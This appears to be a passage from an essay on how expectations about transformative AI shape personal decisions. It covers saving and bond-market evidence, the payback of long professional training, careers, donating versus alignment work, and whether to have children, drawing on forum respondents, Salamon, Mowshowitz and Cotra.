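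*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) used survey answers from US workers in December 2024 and December 2025, drawn from a national panel of about 1,300 household heads. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their income, other things equal. The usual theory of precautionary saving predicts the opposite, that people who fear for their jobs will save more, as the doctor did. The researchers suspect that some of the worried workers were already short of money or expected to be. Being able to afford less than the year before had about twice the effect of worrying about AI. The survey also measured expectations, not actual saving, so it hardly shows that these workers considered saving pointless.

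### What interest rates show

If enough people thought AI would make saving pointless, interest rates should rise, because borrowers would have to offer more to attract scarce savings. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that this holds whether people expect to be much richer later or dead, since both give them less reason to save now. In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly the sum of people's impatience, expected growth in consumption and the yearly risk of death. With 1% for impatience and 2% for growth, the rate is 3%, and an added 2% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 5%. Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and survey forecasts of inflation from 89, Chow et al. found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates.

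Bond markets have not reacted to AI news in this way. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was clearest around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

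Investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, but it is hard to tell what they expect from it. They may think growth will be slower, or that an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which growth speeds up. For example, AI might enrich people who save a lot and want safe assets, or improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. In a later model by Maresca, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. His 2025 model produced one-year rates of 10–16%. Since one economist can get such different results by changing the assumptions, low bond yields are poor evidence that investors have long timelines.

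Real interest rates in the United States have risen this decade, but AI news doesn't seem to be the cause. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that would hold once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day windows around AI news, however, each of their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Investors may have absorbed the news outside those windows, which this method would miss. But as far as anyone can measure, savers are not getting extra interest for the risk that AGI makes their money useless.

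## Children, careers and treating AI as an emergency

People who train for a profession give up income and free time now for a return that comes later. Several respondents in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* argued that ten years of training are worth less if the job may vanish soon afterwards.

The size of the effect depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose two people are 40 years from retirement, and one trains for three years while the other trains for ten. Let m be the median number of years until automation ends their profession, with the same chance in every year. After T years of training, the expected number of years of paid work is

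(m / ln 2) × (0.5^(T/m) − 0.5^(40/m)).

| Median time until the job vanishes | Work after 3 years' training | Work after 10 years' training | Extra pay needed to justify the longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37 years | 30 years | 23% |
| 20 years | 18.8 years | 13.2 years | 42% |
| 10 years | 10.8 years | 6.3 years | 71% |
| 5 years | 4.7 years | 1.8 years | 167% |

With a ten-year median, long training still makes sense for someone whose pay would nearly double. The model leaves out wages during training, which junior doctors receive and most students don't. It also assumes that both jobs are equally exposed to AI, which respondents disagreed about most.

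### Which jobs might last

The doctor in India had picked medicine partly because they expected AI to take it over late. They were no longer aiming for specialisations that take more than ten years. They thought it wise to avoid radiology, because software was getting better at reading images, and surgery, because of progress in soft-bodied robots. Psychiatry seemed safer because patients value human contact. They said that Indian doctors who skip specialisation altogether, and so have no postgraduate degree, have far fewer jobs open to them.

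The doctor was also counting on slow regulators. A surgical robot would have to be demonstrably better than the median surgeon, then become legal, and then win over the public, which might take several years. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects AI to start with jobs that need no government approval, and its record there to persuade regulators to allow it elsewhere. But he also expects human-level AI to take more than four years (his median estimate) to spread through the economy. The payback argument should therefore use the date when employers stop hiring people, which could be well after AGI. The delay may not help the doctor much, because Alexander thinks AI will probably outclass the top human experts before that delay ends.

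Emigrating is a better investment than a medical specialisation for someone with the doctor's worries about India. The doctor thought the country had neither the money to buy what automation produces nor the factories to automate and tax. They would most need citizenship elsewhere if their job disappeared, and a specialisation would be least useful then. Citizenship would also give their family somewhere to go.

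The retired IT manager, whose son and son-in-law both work in the trades, recommended the trades for the grandchildren, arguing that robotics would lag behind AI and that a robotic plumber would take a massive investment. The manager expected the world to need plumbers for at least another twenty years, but also expected AGI in just a few. Both could be true only if robots stay expensive or scarce for well over a decade after AI can do the work of the engineers who design them. That is possible, since factories take time to build, but it is a much stronger claim than that robotics will lag behind AI. The trades do pass the payback test more easily than medicine, because apprentices earn while they learn.

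A parent of two young daughters, one of whom wanted to be an artist and the other a teacher, wondered which careers would stay useful longest. After much thought, they mainly did nothing and encouraged the girls to pursue whatever they liked. This is defensible because the girls won't choose a career for years, and forecasts of which jobs AI will take first have been poor. Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that all the earlier forecasts now seemed wrong. He advised people to consider AI when choosing a new career but not to abandon the job they had. He also recommended learning to code, because if AI wiped out the demand for coding, everyone would have bigger problems. That reasoning might not hold if AI replaced programmers but left everything else as normal.

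### Working on alignment or paying for it

Some respondents had changed their work because they hoped to affect the outcome. The physicist moving into alignment had altruistic reasons, but also didn't want to die or lose the people around them. Another newcomer's only motive was wanting their children and grandchildren to die of old age, since on every timeline they could see, AGI would kill one generation or the other.

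Others had decided they couldn't contribute much. The doctor lacked the mathematics, so they explained the risk on forums where they knew more than most people. The programmer with the 5–10 year timeline doubted they would have succeeded as a researcher even with their best effort. They bought advertisements for podcasts about AI risk, but these efforts had come to seem "slightly more pathetic" as their timeline shortened. They had also stopped organising yearly meetups with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, partly because the shorter timeline made them less keen on the company's work. Short timelines make alignment work more urgent but leave newcomers less time to become good at it.

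Two respondents had dropped plans to donate. One had intended to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the income. They wrote that this had only made sense before the recent surge in funding and before timelines shortened. They were studying alignment instead. They had little confidence that they could help, but not trying seemed foolish and bad for them psychologically. The other, the doctor, thought the billions going into alignment had made donations from an Indian salary irrelevant.

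Money for safety work did seem plentiful in July 2022. A week after the thread, Anna Salamon (2022) wrote in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that the amount people were willing to spend matched her highest hopes from 2008. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the biggest donors to AI safety and related causes, and FTX's Future Fund had planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022. The fund collapsed with the company and left many promised grants unpaid.

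One of the two premises behind the dropped plans weakened within four months, though not completely, because the doctor was also counting what the large AI companies spent on their own research, which didn't depend on FTX. Still, someone deciding how to use decades of income shouldn't rely on one good year for fundraising, especially when much of the money comes from a few people. Shorter timelines are a poor reason for someone who already has a salary to stop donating, since they can give the money this year. The cryptocurrency developer, for example, had become more generous. Shorter timelines are a better reason not to spend ten years training for a lucrative job before donating.

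### Whether to have children

The doctor fully intended to marry and have children, even if the children probably wouldn't live past childhood. The doctor reasoned that they would still rather have lived if a falling turtle had killed them at five. In this argument, the doctor also assumed that living standards wouldn't be visibly collapsing with no hope of recovery, and that the end would be quick and largely painless.

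The respondent who gave up earning to give was reconsidering having children, and thought they were more likely to spend their time and money on existing children or children that people close to them were planning. A parent on the Effective Altruism Forum put plans for a second child on hold indefinitely when their timelines shortened in 2020, although they and their wife both really wanted one. Mowshowitz thinks people should still have children. He would much rather exist for a while than never exist, and he thinks children make their parents' lives better and give them something to protect.

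These answers mix up how good the child's life would be, whether the parents have better uses for their time, and what the parents want for themselves.

A child's prospects depend on P(doom) as well as the timeline. If Alexander's P(doom) of 20% is right, a child born now has roughly an 80% chance or better of avoiding an AI catastrophe while growing up. Jurkovic, in *Mourning a life without AI*, thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, and he doesn't expect to raise a family. A commenter told him that he could almost certainly raise one if he wanted to. This commenter later turned out to see only a 1% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, so much of their disagreement was about AI rather than parenthood.

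The same commenter pointed out that about half of all children used to die before they were 15, so if a 50% risk were reason enough not to have children, people shouldn't have had them for most of history. An opponent replied that those parents had at least hoped each child would live a full life, and that nobody sets out to have a child who they know will die of cancer at ten. Someone else answered that a child with cancer dies while their friends grow up, whereas a child in a global catastrophe loses no more years than other children of the same age. The catastrophe would therefore not be unfair to that child in particular, but the child would still lose those years. For people who agree with the doctor that a short, happy life is better than none, that loss isn't a decisive reason against having children.

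A commenter on Mowshowitz's advice challenged the assumption that the end would be quick. They were very averse to creating someone who might suffer unimaginably, and cited "s-risks", futures containing suffering on an astronomical scale. Others doubted that people alive today were likely to be the victims. The commenter acknowledged that the term also covers spreading wild animal suffering to other planets, so even a high probability of s-risks wouldn't mean a high risk for one child. Refusing to accept any chance of extreme suffering would be a reason not to have children even in a world without AI.

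The argument about time applies to fewer people. Mowshowitz would consider changing his advice only for the very few people uniquely placed to help with AI risk, and he points out that anyone can do only so much creative work in a day. The parent on the Effective Altruism Forum was spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco for work while their wife and child lived in Boston, a trade-off the parent wouldn't normally have made. The parent didn't say whether they were putting off a second child because of the work or because of what might happen to that child.

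Parents' own wishes can decide whether they have children, even if the child would have a good life. Jurkovic had hoped to raise children in a world similar to this one. One of his readers didn't want to feel helpless to protect a newborn from a misaligned superintelligence, and looked forward to becoming a parent after AGI instead. Another, who already had a two-year-old son, wrote that if the world ended tomorrow they would still have loved those two years.

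Parents also have to decide what to tell their children. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the risk from his children, but sees no use in stressing that they may not grow up. Another parent reported that their four-year-old, after learning what killed the dinosaurs, would look out the window for asteroids without seeming upset. By 2026, parents' worry about AI had spread well beyond forums like LessWrong. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who stopped in the street when she read warnings of human extinction on her way home from dropping her children at school.

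### What an emergency justifies

In about 2016 Salamon really wanted a child, but her timelines were short and she thought she could contribute to AI safety. Waiting until after AGI seems to allow both the work and the child, and she tried it. She first examined her feelings with every technique she knew and consulted people whose insight she trusted. Her instincts seemed to favour waiting, and a few years later the people around her mostly still thought it had worked. But she eventually fell into "a sort of bleached out depression", in which she had trouble caring about anything. She believes that giving up on a child was part of the cause, though she found this very hard to see directly.

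This is one person's account of her own past, and other things could have caused the depression. But neither she nor her friends noticed the problem for years, which shows how unreliable early reports can be. The respondents who wrote in July 2022 that their changes were going well had often only just made them. Postponing a child is also harder to undo than leaving a job because of AI, since people can usually find another job later, but a woman who waits ten years may not be able to have a child.

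Salamon's post asks more generally what people should give up because they consider AI an emergency. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, exercise or time with friends, or by running up debt, but they are borrowing from their future selves. She argues that the right amount to borrow depends on how long the emergency will last. If a problem must be solved in five hours, skipping a night's sleep may make sense. If there is a year to solve it, people will probably achieve more by sleeping as usual tonight.

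Whether to treat AI as an emergency also depends on how well people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may be right to work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because they know the money will solve the problem. Without a reliable plan, Salamon thinks, people should hold on to general abilities, such as health, friendships, curiosity and a wide range of skills, because these are more likely to be useful than whatever people would gain by giving them up.

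She thought that the most dangerous period for AI could be only a couple of years away or more than thirty, and that nobody had an accurate understanding of how to make AI safe. So she wanted people to build up long-term abilities, and wasn't happy to see them put off love or children because of AI. The lack of understanding mattered more to her than the timescale, which makes her argument less dated than it looks. Someone who now shares Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year has more reason than in 2022 to sacrifice the long term for the short term. But by her own example, even a one-year deadline doesn't justify regularly losing sleep, and it justifies neglecting everything else only for people who know what would help.

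Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety lab Redwood Research, questioned this. He said some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. He suggested that if many more people will join the field later, it could make sense for such a person to try the longer hours, even at the risk of burning out and leaving for good. Salamon agreed that this might be right if everything depended on one engineering project over a year or two. But she replied that in the real field, newcomers become more useful with experience, and confused problems need people who can notice that a project no longer makes sense. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because by then others would be doing nearly all the work, but in 2022 she thought her contribution still mattered.

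She also used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "belief in belief", which means thinking that one ought to believe something without really expecting it to be true. Salamon suspected that many people believed in AI safety projects only in this sense, sometimes because they wanted to work at the organisations running them. She feared that something similar happens to people who plan to have children after the Singularity. They may sincerely say they are only waiting, while a deeper part of them concludes they have given up. Her evidence for the wider pattern was informal. She could easily recall five people who had told her they had lost their hobbies or intellectual interests because of worrying about AI or joining effective altruism, and she suspected the same of about 20 more.

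One reader noticed that participants treated children almost entirely as a goal of their parents and hardly considered whether an expected catastrophe should affect the decision to have one for the child's sake. Salamon's experience shows how postponing a child can harm a parent, but it doesn't help someone who is worried about what kind of life the child would have.

### One world or two

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, liked Salamon's post but objected to treating AI and daily life as separate. He wrote that parents who want their children to go to college should save for the fees and also look for ways to keep AI from killing the family first, as parts of the same goal. After reading that Salamon had postponed having a child, he moved towards her view on having children and wondered whether he was making a similar mistake.

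Another commenter doubted that the two efforts are comparable for an individual. Sending a child to a top American college instead of a state school costs about $200,000 more over four years and might make their education 10% better. Nobody can reduce the risk from AI by close to 10% for that money. Parents who care mostly about their own children will usually do more for them with the college fund, because one family's effect on AI risk is so small. This holds even though Bensinger is right that there is only one world and that a catastrophe would ruin ordinary plans. The case for working on alignment therefore has to rest mainly on the benefit to other people's children.

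In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, argues that people trying to reduce the risk from AI should work in a "Fast World", in which AI transforms everything within a few years, but live in a "Slow World", in which there is always more time. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward to decades of happiness with them without silently counting down, and she doesn't want to pity teenagers for studying. She also thinks people who believe they have little time make impulsive choices that they later regret. She admits that living in the Slow World is a form of denial.

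A philosopher friend of hers published a reply in favour of living fast, arguing that retreating to the slow world avoids the issue and that people hoping to influence the future have no time to waste. Readers objected that speed isn't the same as impact, and that constant urgency can resemble the manic episodes of bipolar disorder. Sarah's approach seems safer as a guide to feelings than to decisions. Someone can celebrate an engagement as if the marriage will last fifty years and still check, once or twice a year, whether their savings and career plans fit what they believe about AI.

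Cotra considers her AI timeline in a private decision without panic. She is 31, and in *Til death or the Singularity* she puts her chance of dying because of AI before 40 at one in six. *Should you marry her?* gives her advice to men who can't decide whether to propose. She has tended to value the rest of a normal lifespan at about thirty times the next year, so three years spent finding someone new would use up 10% of it. The same search would use up 30% of the ten years she expects a new marriage to last, if every year counts equally. A new partner would therefore have to be much better to be worth the wait.
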